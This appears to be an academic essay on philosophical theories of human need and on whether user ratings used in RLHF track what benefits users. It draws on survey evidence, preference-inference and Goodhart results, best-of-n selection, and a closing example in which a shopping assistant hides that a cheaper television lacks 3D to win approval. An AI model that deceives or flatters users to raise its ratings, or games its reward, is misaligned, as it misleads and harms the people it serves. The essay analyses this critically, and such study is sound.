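Many statements about needs are incomplete without a goal. If Mary needs a hat, for example, she might need it to avoid sunburn. The political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1965 that all needs are like this, so a need has no moral weight apart from the goal it serves. An arsonist's need for a match, for instance, gives nobody a reason to provide one.

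David Wiggins rejected this view in "Claims of Need", an essay from the 1980s. He agreed that some needs depend on a person's goals but thought that others, which philosophers call categorical needs, do not. Someone has a categorical need for a thing if going without it would harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a baby who needs a clean nappy. It would be bizarre to ask what the baby needs it for, because anyone who knows what babies and nappies are knows the answer.

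The harm definition explains why needs and wants can differ. Wanting a thing depends on how a person thinks of it, while needing it depends on what would happen to them without it. Diabetics needed insulin long before anyone had heard of it. A person can also badly want a holiday home but not be harmed by never owning one. In the quarrel, the user may want the angry message even though they need the friend.

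Harry Frankfurt, in "Necessity and Desire" (1984), asked which needs have a stronger moral claim than desires. Some needs exist only because of a desire the person could give up, such as a collector's need for the last stamp in a set. Others come from a desire the person can't get rid of, such as an addict's need for a drug. Others don't depend on desire at all, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt thought only the addict's and the patient's needs have special weight, because going without harms them but not the collector. This seems to imply that a user who can't stop talking to a chatbot about a quarrel every night needs the chatbot, at least until the compulsion passes.

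Wiggins set a stricter test for the needs that matter most. He called a need "vital" only if leaving it unmet would be seriously bad, the person couldn't easily change so as to do without, and hardly anything else would serve instead. Company is probably a vital need for most people, though the company of a particular friend often isn't.

Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, argues that Wiggins's definition leaves out many ordinary needs. On that definition, a person needs something only if they have it in every realistic future in which they escape harm. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset could get through the night with a campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy, so Wiggins would have to deny that they need any one of these. On his definition, they would need only something that keeps them warm or takes them to safety.

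Colton instead compares what would happen with the thing and what would happen without it. Write $P$ for having it, $w_T$ for how well the person's life goes on average over a stretch of time $T$, $W$ for the total from now on, and $\theta$ for the level at which life is satisfactory. The person needs $P$ if, for some stretch $T$,

$$w_T(\text{not }P) < \theta, \qquad w_T(\text{not }P) < w_T(P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W(\text{not }P) < W(P)$$

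A person needs something only if going without it would make part of their life unsatisfactory and worse than it would have been, and would also make the rest of their life worse in total. Because of the second condition, nobody needs to skip a trip to the dentist. Skipping it would make tomorrow more pleasant, but going doesn't make the rest of their life worse in total.

Suppose each of the user's evenings is scored from 0 to 10, and 5 is satisfactory. A user with nobody else would score 6 on each of the next 100 evenings if they kept the friend and 3 if they lost the friend, so they need the friendship. A user with a dozen close friends would drop from 7 to 6.5 without this one. They would lose 50 points in total, but no part of their life would become unsatisfactory, so they don't need this particular friend. The isolated user doesn't need to send the angry message if it would end the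 friendship. Sending it might raise tonight's score from 4 to 6, but they would lose 300 points later.

People also need protection from things that may never happen, such as car crashes. Colton handles these cases by using expected welfare instead of actual welfare. If the message had an even chance of ending the friendship, the isolated user's expected score on each later evening would be 4.5, which is below satisfactory, so that user needs to hold back even though the friend might well forgive them.

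### Five lists of needs

Knowing what a need is doesn't settle which needs people have. The best-known lists have been defended in quite different ways, and "need" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

The psychologist Abraham Maslow published his hierarchy of needs in 1943 as a theory of motivation. He thought that hunger and other bodily needs dominate people's behaviour until they are mostly met, and that safety, love, esteem and finally self-actualisation (realising one's potential) then become more important. He thought people could start on one level before finishing the one below, and guessed, as an illustration, that an average citizen might have met 85% of their bodily needs, 50% of their need for love and 10% of their need for self-actualisation. Maslow drew mainly on clinical experience, and he later studied self-actualisation in a small group of people he had selected himself.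 The needs in his hierarchy are primarily motives, so it takes a further argument to show that people are harmed when these needs go unmet.

Len Doyal and Ian Gough made an argument of that kind in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). They claimed that to take part in any form of life without serious impairment, people need physical health and autonomy, meaning the mental competence to deliberate and choose. This also partly answers Barry, because even if all needs depend on goals, people need health and a working mind for nearly any goal they might adopt. Doyal and Gough then used social science to work out what secures health and autonomy, which gave them a longer list of intermediate needs and ways to measure whether those needs are met.

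The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef and two colleagues proposed nine needs in *Human Scale Development*, first published in Spanish in 1986. They wanted a tool that poor communities could use to examine their own situation. They held that people in every culture and period have the same few needs but meet them in different ways.

Martha Nussbaum's ten items are capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something. A person who is fasting has the capability to be well nourished, but a person who is starving does not. Nussbaum asks what a life worthy of human dignity must include, and has revised her answer after discussion with people in several countries. She hopes that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that capability theorists who restrict themselves to essential capabilities are doing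 much the same work as needs theorists.

Self-determination theory began with laboratory studies in the 1970s, in which the psychologist Edward Deci found that paying students to solve puzzles could make them less interested in the puzzles afterwards. He and Richard Ryan came to think that people do well psychologically only if they experience autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). Their "autonomy" is the experience of acting willingly, for reasons one accepts as one's own. This differs from Doyal and Gough's autonomy, because a prisoner can deliberate well and still do almost nothing willingly.

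| List | What is on it | What its authors rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow | Bodily needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, self-actualisation | Clinical experience and a theory of motivation |
| Doyal and Gough | Physical health and autonomy, secured by intermediate needs such as clean water, housing, health care, security in childhood, close relationships and education | An argument about what taking part in any form of life requires, then social science |
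| Max-Neef | Subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity, freedom | Development work in Latin America and a claim about all cultures |
| Nussbaum | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; control over one's environment | A philosophical argument about dignity, revised through discussion across cultures |
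| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence, relatedness | Experiments on motivation and surveys in many countries |

### Needs and satisfiers

Lists this short can cover very different lives only because they leave out satisfiers. A Bedouin may claim to need camels and a young New Yorker reliable trains, but needs theorists say that both need a way of getting about, and that camels and trains are satisfiers of that need. This is their reply to sceptics, who conclude from such cases that no single list could include both people's needs. Satisfiers also vary within a society. Some people meet their need for recreation by listening to music, while others can meet it only by walking up mountains.

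In *Needs and artificial intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2022) want developers to build AI systems that take account of needs. They point out that one need can have many satisfiers and that one satisfier can serve several needs. Dinner with a friend, for example, provides both food and company. They also concede that researchers have no agreed definition of a need, which makes it hard to design a system to serve needs.

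Max-Neef also classified satisfiers by how they affect needs. Some serve several needs together, as breastfeeding provides food, protection and affection. Some meet one need so thoroughly that they get in the way of others, as when parents protect a child from every risk. Pseudo-satisfiers produce a feeling that a need is met when it isn't. Reply A could be one, because the user may feel understood while learning nothing about why the friend made the remark. A rating collected at that moment would probably be as high for a convincing pseudo-satisfier as for a reply that met the need.

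Soper observes in *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay named after Doyal and Gough's book, that making a universal list more abstract makes it less offensive to cultural relativists but also less helpful to anyone making policy. This is a drawback of the list's flexibility. Everyone can agree that the user needs close relationships, but a developer still has to decide whether the chatbot should draft the message.

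### Evidence from surveys

Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested a list of needs much like Maslow's in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011). They used answers that the Gallup World Poll collected from 60,865 people in 123 countries between 2005 and 2010. The questions covered food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and self-direction. For example, people reported whether they had someone to count on in an emergency and whether they had chosen how to spend the previous day. They also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and reported their good and bad feelings from the day before.

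People whose needs were met reported higher well-being in every region of the world. Ratings of life as a whole were most closely linked to food, shelter and other basic needs, while good feelings were most closely linked to social support and respect. Each need's link to well-being was largely the same whether or not the person's other needs were met. People who were short of food still seemed to benefit from friends, which counts against a strict version of Maslow's hierarchy.

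Researchers have tested self-determination theory across cultures more directly, partly because critics suspected that autonomy was a Western concern. Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,051 people, averaging 20 years old, in Belgium, China, the United States and Peru. Satisfaction of each of the three needs independently predicted well-being, and frustration of each independently predicted ill-being, to a similar degree in all four countries. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, cites a 2013 study of eight cultures for the same broad conclusion.

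Chen and colleagues also asked how much people wanted each need satisfied. If needs were just strong desires, satisfying them should matter more for people who wanted them satisfied more. The strength of the desire made no detectable difference. This is the most relevant survey result for the dispute between needs and preferences, and it favours needs. However, a preference theorist could reply that people are poor judges of how much they want autonomy, and that failing to detect a difference doesn't show there isn't one.

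Kennon Sheldon and colleagues (2001) compared ten candidate needs by asking students in the United States and South Korea about the most satisfying events in their recent lives. Autonomy, competence and relatedness ranked near the top in both countries, but so did self-esteem, which self-determination theory doesn't treat as a separate basic need. Money and luxury ranked much lower. So surveys can help decide between lists of needs, and can undermine the claim that a need matters in only one culture.

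Surveys that correlate met needs with well-being can't easily show that something is a need. The same person usually reports both, so a cheerful mood or a habit of giving high scores will raise both. Well-being can also help people meet their needs, since happy people may find it easier to make friends. And some questions overlap. Having felt loved yesterday is close to having felt good yesterday, so a correlation between the two isn't surprising.

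Even a causal effect would not be enough to show that something is a need, because a need is something people can't do well without. Suppose 80 of 100 people with close friends report that their lives are going well, compared with 50 of 100 people without close friends. The correlation is about 0.31, which psychologists would take seriously. But the 50 who say they are doing well without close friends may not need them, may have something else that meets the same need, or may be worse off than they report. The correlation doesn't show which of these is true. Treating such reports as the test of what people need would also bring back the problem of adaptive preferences.

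### Objections to welfare as needs

The definition of need relies on harm, and to harm someone is plausibly to make their life go worse. A critic can therefore say that needs theorists have assumed a theory of welfare without saying so. Colton's definition clearly depends on one, since $w$ and $W$ measure how good the person's life is, and Colton deliberately leaves open whether that consists in pleasure, flourishing or something else. If Heathwood is right that welfare is the satisfaction of desires, one can put his sum into Colton's formula. People would then need whatever prevents too many of their desires from being frustrated, and needs would not be an alternative to preferences.

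One response is to define harm without mentioning welfare. Doyal and Gough define it as serious impairment in taking part in social life. This is easier to observe than welfare, but the definition seems to imply that a contented hermit is badly off, unless it counts withdrawal as a form of participation. Defining harm as the loss of what people need would be circular. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, discuss the same difficulty for the liberal principle that harm to others can justify coercion, which also depends on restricting what counts as harm without leaving out real cases.

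A needs theorist can also accept that what people need depends on a theory of welfare, but reply that this matters little in ordinary cases. Illness, hunger and isolation are bad for nearly everyone on nearly every theory, much as Hausman's platitudes suggest. So people who disagree about what welfare is can still agree on most of what human beings need. They disagree about cases like the user who is content with friends who belittle them. Whether that user needs respect depends on the theory of welfare, and calling respect a need doesn't settle which theory is right. The objection therefore shows that needs can't replace a theory of welfare, but they can still serve as a guide where the theories agree.

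Needs may also cover too little, since a person can have every need met and still lack most of what they care about. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who could have either exercise equipment, which would protect their health, or an extension to their library. The scholars prefer the extension, even though health is a need and a bigger library isn't. It would be odd to insist that the equipment does more for them.

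Raising the threshold would make the account cover more of welfare. The political theorist David Miller sets it at a minimally decent life in one's own society, so literacy is a need in an industrial country but perhaps not everywhere. Colton argues that the ordinary threshold is higher, because nobody would congratulate a friend who described their life as minimally decent. But the higher the threshold, the closer needs come to welfare in general, and the less reason there is to give them special priority. If people needed everything that would make their lives excellent, the scholars would need the library too, and so would anyone else who wanted one very much.

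It seems better to let needs set a minimum and to measure welfare above it in some other way. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build a formal model of this kind from the capability approach. Each person has a claim to reach a threshold in each of several areas of life, and above that, what benefits them depends on their own plans. They keep the areas separate because they doubt that every part of a life can be measured on a single scale. On this view, a large gain in income wouldn't automatically make up for losing all one's friends.

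Needs can conflict, and the lists don't agree on an order. Maslow put esteem, which for him included independence, after love. As Varshney describes it, self-determination theory gives autonomy the most important role and treats relatedness and competence as part of the background. The two rankings imply opposite advice for a user who can keep a friendship only by apologising for things they didn't do. Wiggins's criteria are more useful here because they let us compare the two losses by how bad each would be, how hard it is to adapt to and whether it has a substitute. An isolated user might reasonably put the friendship first, and a user with many friends might put self-respect first.

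That leaves the question of who applies the criteria. Griffin thought the scholars should weigh their own needs against their other interests, and Doyal and Gough wanted people in need and experts to decide together how to meet those needs. This helps answer the charge of paternalism, but it also gives people's preferences some authority again. For example, a user who wants the angry message may rank vindication above company.

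People's needs can also conflict with one another's. Suppose one person is short of 1,000 kilocalories a day, another is short of 500, and there are only 600 to share. Dividing them in proportion gives 400 and 200, which leaves the hungrier person 600 short and the other 300. Giving 550 and 50 leaves both 450 short. If the aim were only to relieve as much hunger as possible, the two divisions would be equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no single principle of distribution by need is right for all cases of scarcity.

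A principle that adds up benefits, even with extra weight for the worst off, can favour curing many minor headaches over giving one person a kidney transplant. The philosopher Roger Crisp proposes setting trivial needs aside until the serious ones are met, though he admits that everything then depends on where one draws the line between the two. Standard RLHF does not separate trivial needs from serious ones, so a reply that slightly pleases thousands of users can earn a high average reward even if it leads a few isolated users to lose their only friend.

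### The needs at stake in the quarrel

Close companionship is the most obvious need at stake, and it appears in some form on all five lists. Respect may also be at stake if the friend has made many such remarks. Autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense may be too, because a user who sends a message written by a chatbot may not feel that sending it was their own act. Some of the users Sharma and colleagues described seem to have felt this way. The friend also has needs, and may have nobody but the user to meet them.

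To know whether a reply served these needs, one would first have to know the user's circumstances. London and Heidari write what a person manages to do and be as

$$b = f(x;\, s,\, c)$$

where $x$ stands for the person's resources, $s$ for their society, $c$ for their own characteristics and $f$ for the way they use the resources. They count information as a resource, so a chatbot's reply is part of $x$. The same reply can therefore have very different results for a user who is good at making friends and one who isn't. One would also have to find out whether this friendship had been meeting the user's needs in the first place. If the friend had belittled them for years, ending the friendship might serve them better than keeping it.

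One would then have to compare what happened after reply A with what would have happened after reply B. Nobody can observe both for the same user, but a researcher could randomly give similar users one reply or the other and contact them some months later. The researcher could ask, for example, whether they still saw the friend, had someone to turn to in an emergency, and regarded the decision as their own. Asking only whether they were satisfied would bring back the problems with self-reports.

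A good outcome for one user wouldn't prove much, since an isolated user who sent the message and kept the friend may just have been lucky.

Averages could mislead as well. Suppose one user in ten is isolated and loses 3 points an evening after reply A, while the other nine gain 0.4 points each because they no longer see a tiresome friend. The average user gains 0.06 points, so the experiment would slightly favour A. To notice the harm, the researcher would have to ask all the users about their friends and then look at the isolated users separately.

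## Whether ratings can show what is good for the rater

Ratings are plentiful and cheap to collect, while an experiment that follows users for months is slow and expensive, so it would be convenient if a developer could work out what is good for people from their ratings alone. But the developer also needs a view of how people's wants lead to the ratings they give, and the ratings don't supply it. People rely on similar views when they make inferences about each other. A host who sees a guest take a third helping and concludes that the guest likes the dish is assuming that the guest isn't just eating out of politeness.

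### Goals and errors that fit the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation and stands for what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, which is what the person does in every situation:

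$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to infer the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. Every possible reward function fits $\pi$ when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem either, since answering a question is also behaviour.

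Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Three absurd accounts of a person turn out to be among the simplest:

1. The person wants nothing, and their planner just outputs what they do.
2. The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
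3. The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, because it also has to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for wine and, separately, for chocolate.

Simplicity doesn't distinguish a realistic account of a person from one with the opposite preferences either. Suppose someone wants $R$ and uses planner $p$ to choose actions. Someone who wants $-R$, and whose planner reverses the sign of its input before applying $p$, would behave identically, and describing them takes only two extra minus signs.

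Parts of this argument are informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that realistic accounts are long. The mirror image is harder to avoid, because it needs only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

The same problem arises with realistic accounts as well as absurd ones. Suppose two users, Nadia and Omar, each quarrel with a friend, type the same question, and choose the angry draft, reply A, over reply B. Nadia has few other friends and wants to keep this one. She thinks plain speaking wins people over. Omar, whose friend has belittled him for years, wants the friendship to end and expects the message to end it.

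Suppose the friendship would in fact survive 30% of the time after A and 70% after B. Nadia gets 1 point if it survives and −1 if it ends, and Omar gets the reverse.

| | Expected points after A | Expected points after B |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Omar | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Omar chose the reply that was better for him and Nadia chose the one that was worse for her, but the reward model learns the same thing from both because their prompts and choices are identical.

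Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. When Alice calls Bob's bet, she may want his money and think his hand is weak, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is strong. The call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites.

Raters' beliefs affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a human study in which priming people to think differently about an AI agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and a rater who doubts it will prefer the inland road, even if both care equally about speed and safety.

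In ordinary life, one could distinguish Nadia from Omar by telling them how their friends were likely to react. Nadia would switch to B and Omar would not. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that one could find out what Alice wants in this way, by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards. But this method assumes that people choose more sensibly when they know more. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

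The Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as noise, which is another normative assumption. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) point out in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* that, under this assumption, a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit would seem to really want to smoke.

### One user with two selves

The smoker knows the facts, so the gap between behaviour and interests comes from a conflict within one person. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled such conflicts in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, with social media and video sites in mind. They assumed a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy but can only see how long they stay. They compare it to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

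In the model, a user consumes one item after another. An impulsive self reacts to each item, and a reflective self looks ahead and decides whether the visit is worthwhile. The model has four parameters:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- $W$ is what the reflective self could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the span of the content.
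- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next item without thinking. They call this moreishness.

To find the expected length of a session, start with the items that the reflective self wants. It consumes one item, wants a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$, and so on, and $1 + q + q^2 + \dots$ adds up to $1/(1-q)$. Each of these items brings a net gain of $\bar v - W$. After that, the reflective self has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$ and brings nothing. Writing $T$ for the number of items and $S$ for the reflective self's utility,

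$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The model can also describe a chatbot if each item is a reply. Let $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$, and compare two designs. The first helps users think a quarrel through and does not hook them. The second is useful for a shorter time but ends most replies by offering to draft another version of the message.

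| | $q$ | $p$ | Replies wanted | Replies read | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Second design | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Sessions average the same length under both designs, but users get four times as much utility from the first. If the developer makes the second design more moreish, sessions grow longer, up to 15 replies at $p = 10/11$, but by then utility has fallen to zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so a developer who tracked only session length would see it rise steadily until the user left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the design with the longest sessions gives users no net benefit.

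Moreishness isn't always bad, because people can also value on reflection what they impulsively want more of. If value rises with moreishness, session length and utility can both increase for a while before they diverge.

A thumbs-up has the same weakness as a long session if the impulsive self does the clicking. The model also counts only the reflective self's utility, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Lyngs and colleagues wrote a fictional dialogue between technology executives in which a libertarian challenges this assumption by asking what entitles the designers to decide which of a person's conflicting desires should win.

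### Pooling different raters

Nadia's hopes, Omar's history and a user's mood when clicking all affect ratings, but the reward model receives none of this information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context and studies what a reward model learns without it.

They imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, government aid for students from low-income families. Most of the chatbot's users are well off and would rather read about something else, so training removes the information. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, but 80% of users prefer answers that leave it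 out.

The reward model ranks the majority's preferred answer higher when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given enough data spread evenly over all pairs, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often, on average, raters would prefer it to the others.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose the quarrel example also has a reply C, a bland paragraph about conflict in general, and raters fall into two groups with the following utilities.

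| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% of raters | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 1.4 | 6 | 0.4 |

B beats both A and C by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. A wins only 40% of the time against B, but everyone prefers it to C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks A first. Most raters prefer B to either alternative, and B has by far the highest average utility, but it loses because a minority ranks it below even the bland paragraph.

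Better statistics can't fix this in general, because comparisons don't record how much people care. If the smaller group valued A at 100 instead of 2, everyone would make the same choices, but A's average utility would be 40.6 and it would then be the best reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average utility.

A developer can at least detect some of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases. A model trained on both sets of judgements, without labels showing which standard applied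 to each pair, did so in 25.1%.

They also trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. On the mixed data, the text explained a smaller share of the variation in scores, which is a sign of hidden context. With the better of two versions, judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4% but slightly lowered accuracy on helpfulness. This works when raters visibly disagree, so it wouldn't help Nadia, who made the same choice as Omar.

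### Selecting the most approved answer

A developer might use ratings despite knowing they are an imperfect signal. Whether that helps users depends on how the ratings are imperfect and how strongly the developer selects for high ratings. The simplest form of selection is best-of-n sampling, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes. The chatbot writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

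Let $a$ be an answer's approval and $b$ its benefit to the user, both measured in standard deviations from the average answer. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, one can write

$$b = \rho\, a + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; e$$

where $e$ is everything about the benefit that approval doesn't reflect. Because $e$ is independent of $a$, picking the most approved answer leaves $e$ at zero on average. The expected benefit is therefore $\rho$ times the expected approval of the winner. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a correlation of 0.6, selection gains $0.6 \times 1.77 = 1.06$ standard deviations of benefit. With a correlation of −0.2, it loses 0.35.

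The relevant correlation is between ratings and benefit to the rater among candidate answers to the same prompt. A developer could find a correlation of 0.6 across all conversations, mostly because good answers about recipes please people, even if the correlation among replies to angry users was −0.2.

Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often than normal distributions do. If the errors in approval are heavy-tailed, the top-scoring answer may rank first because of an error. As a crude illustration, suppose the correlation is still 0.6, but one answer in 1,000 receives an enormous score unrelated to its benefit. Whenever such an answer is among the candidates, it ranks first, even though its expected benefit is only average.

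| Answers to choose from | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation −0.2 | Correlation 0.6 with rare wild scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.06 | −0.35 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | −0.65 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | −0.77 | 0.00 |

With 16 candidates, the wild scores hardly matter, so a small trial would not reveal the problem, but selection achieves nothing with 10,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger. Three of them appear in the table: steady improvement, immediate decline, and improvement followed by decline. The fourth is decline followed by improvement.

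Researchers have proved more general versions of this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper bound, selecting for ever higher scores raises true value without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a lighter one, the gain in true value eventually shrinks to nothing. The RLHF penalty for drifting away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because a policy can behave almost exactly like the original and occasionally produce a wildly overrated answer, greatly raising its average score while adding little to the penalty.

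Kwa and colleagues also checked two small open reward models for heavy tails and mostly found distributions that appeared light-tailed. They searched for text with extremely high scores and found none worth exploiting. These results are mildly reassuring about extreme scores, but they note that errors are probably not independent of true value.

When the true value is a user's welfare, the dependence between error and benefit may matter more than how heavy the error's tails are. The most flattering replies may please users because they leave out what the user needs to hear, in which case large errors go with low benefits. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a heavy-tailed example of this kind in which benefit falls to its minimum as selection gets stronger. When error and benefit are jointly normal, they find that benefit keeps rising with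 selection, even if the two are correlated, as long as benefit varies more than the error does. This condition rules out a negative correlation between approval and benefit. It might well hold for recipes but could easily fail for replies to a furious user.

### When approval tracks benefit

For many requests, a user's approval is about as good as any evidence a developer could get. Approval should track benefit if the rater has seen what the answer led to, can tell a good result from a bad one, and is the person harmed by a bad one. The first condition protects against mistaken forecasts like Nadia's, the second protects against poor judgement, and the third ensures that the rater isn't approving something that harms someone else instead. These conditions are close to those under which Hausman would treat preferences as evidence of welfare.

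Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up their household spending by month. They try two formulas, compare January's total with their bank statement, and choose one. A wrong total is easy to spot, and it would hurt their own budget. If such users pick the better formula 95% of the time, and either was equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that the chosen formula is better are 19 to 1. The evidence is imperfect, since a formula that fails when the user adds a row next month will get the same approval today as one that keeps working.

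The quarrel meets none of the conditions. The user rates the reply before the friend has read any message, the user is too angry to judge well, and some of the harm falls on the friend.

Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee that approval tracks benefit. An adaptive preference, like that of the user who is content with friends who belittle them, could persist even when all three are met. The conditions aren't strictly necessary either. A nurse who works as an annotator can recognise good advice about a stranger's wound, even though the nurse wouldn't suffer if the advice were bad.

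Some theoretical results also favour approval. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model ranks answers by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length is nearly as good as maximising utility when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. For example, suppose that $p$ never exceeds 0.05, the average value of an item always lies within 0.1 of 3, and the best design for users has sessions of ten items. Choosing the design with the longest sessions would then reduce users' utility by at most about 2.2 points out of roughly 20.

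Ratings can also be useful when approval and benefit are only loosely related. With a correlation of 0.6, choosing the highest-rated of 16 responses still raised benefit by a full standard deviation. The drop in made-up claims with InstructGPT is a real example of a benefit that raters could at least partly see.

### What breaks the tie

If raters are wrong in a known way, their ratings are still informative. Users who picked the worse of two replies 90% of the time would give a developer as much information as users who picked the better one 90% of the time, if the developer knew which kind of user they were. Ratings can't show which kind they are, so the developer needs other data and some assumption about what those data mean.

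A second choice made under better conditions is one kind of evidence about what is good for the rater. For example, Nadia would change her mind after hearing how the friend was likely to react. Ratings given after the consequences are known, called hindsight feedback, would also provide such evidence.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to detect moreishness. A developer could ask users how long they had wanted to stay. In the two chatbot designs above, the answers would average ten replies for the first and five for the second. The developer could also insert a suggested break, which would make little difference to users of the first design but would let many users of the second stop. In surveys after each session, reported utility among very long sessions should rise with length in the first design and fall in the second. The developer could also check whether sessions were getting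 longer while fewer people came back.

When pooling ratings from many people, it helps to record who they are and how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people could report their utilities as numbers, ordinary regression on those numbers would recover the average utility. But one person's 7 may be another's 4, so this also assumes that people use the scale in the same way.

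All of these data rest on assumptions. Preferring the survey to the session length means siding with the user's reflective self. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, one executive proposes minimising the regret users feel about what they did. Another replies that regret is also unreliable, because people might have regretted the alternative even more. She suggests learning from older users with similar lives, or relying on experts for things that make almost everyone miserable, such as loneliness. Each proposal would settle which of a user's conflicting preferences to follow, but they could settle it differently for the same user.

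The assumptions can be fairly modest, though, and the researcher needn't collect much extra data. Suppose the researcher accepted a follow-up measure as a fair guide to how well a reply had served a user. About 100 randomly assigned replies to similar quarrels, each with a rating and a follow-up, would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from one of −0.2, since the margin of error would be less than 0.2 either way. Random errors in the follow-up measure would pull the correlation towards zero without reversing it. Differences in cheerfulness between users would push it up, as in the surveys on needs. To avoid that, the researcher could check whether the two friends still saw each other, but for Omar that measure would count the wrong way.

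## Ratings given before the consequences are known

A user who tests a spreadsheet formula before rating it already knows whether it works. Someone who asks for advice about a friend, a purchase or a career usually rates the reply before acting on it, so the rating depends on how they expect things to turn out. Often they expect a good result mainly because of the reply itself. A system trained on such ratings can raise its score by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic about the same advice.

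### A shopping assistant that hides a missing feature

Suppose a customer wants a television that plays 3D films. A set that does is worth $1,700 to them, and one that doesn't is worth $600. A shop sells the first kind for $1,475 and the second for $953. If an assistant honestly explains the difference, the customer buys the more expensive set. If the assistant recommends the cheaper set and hides that it can't play 3D films, the customer buys that one.

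| | Gain the customer expects | Actual gain | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | $225 | $225 | $0 |
| Misleading reply | $747 | −$353 | $1,100 |

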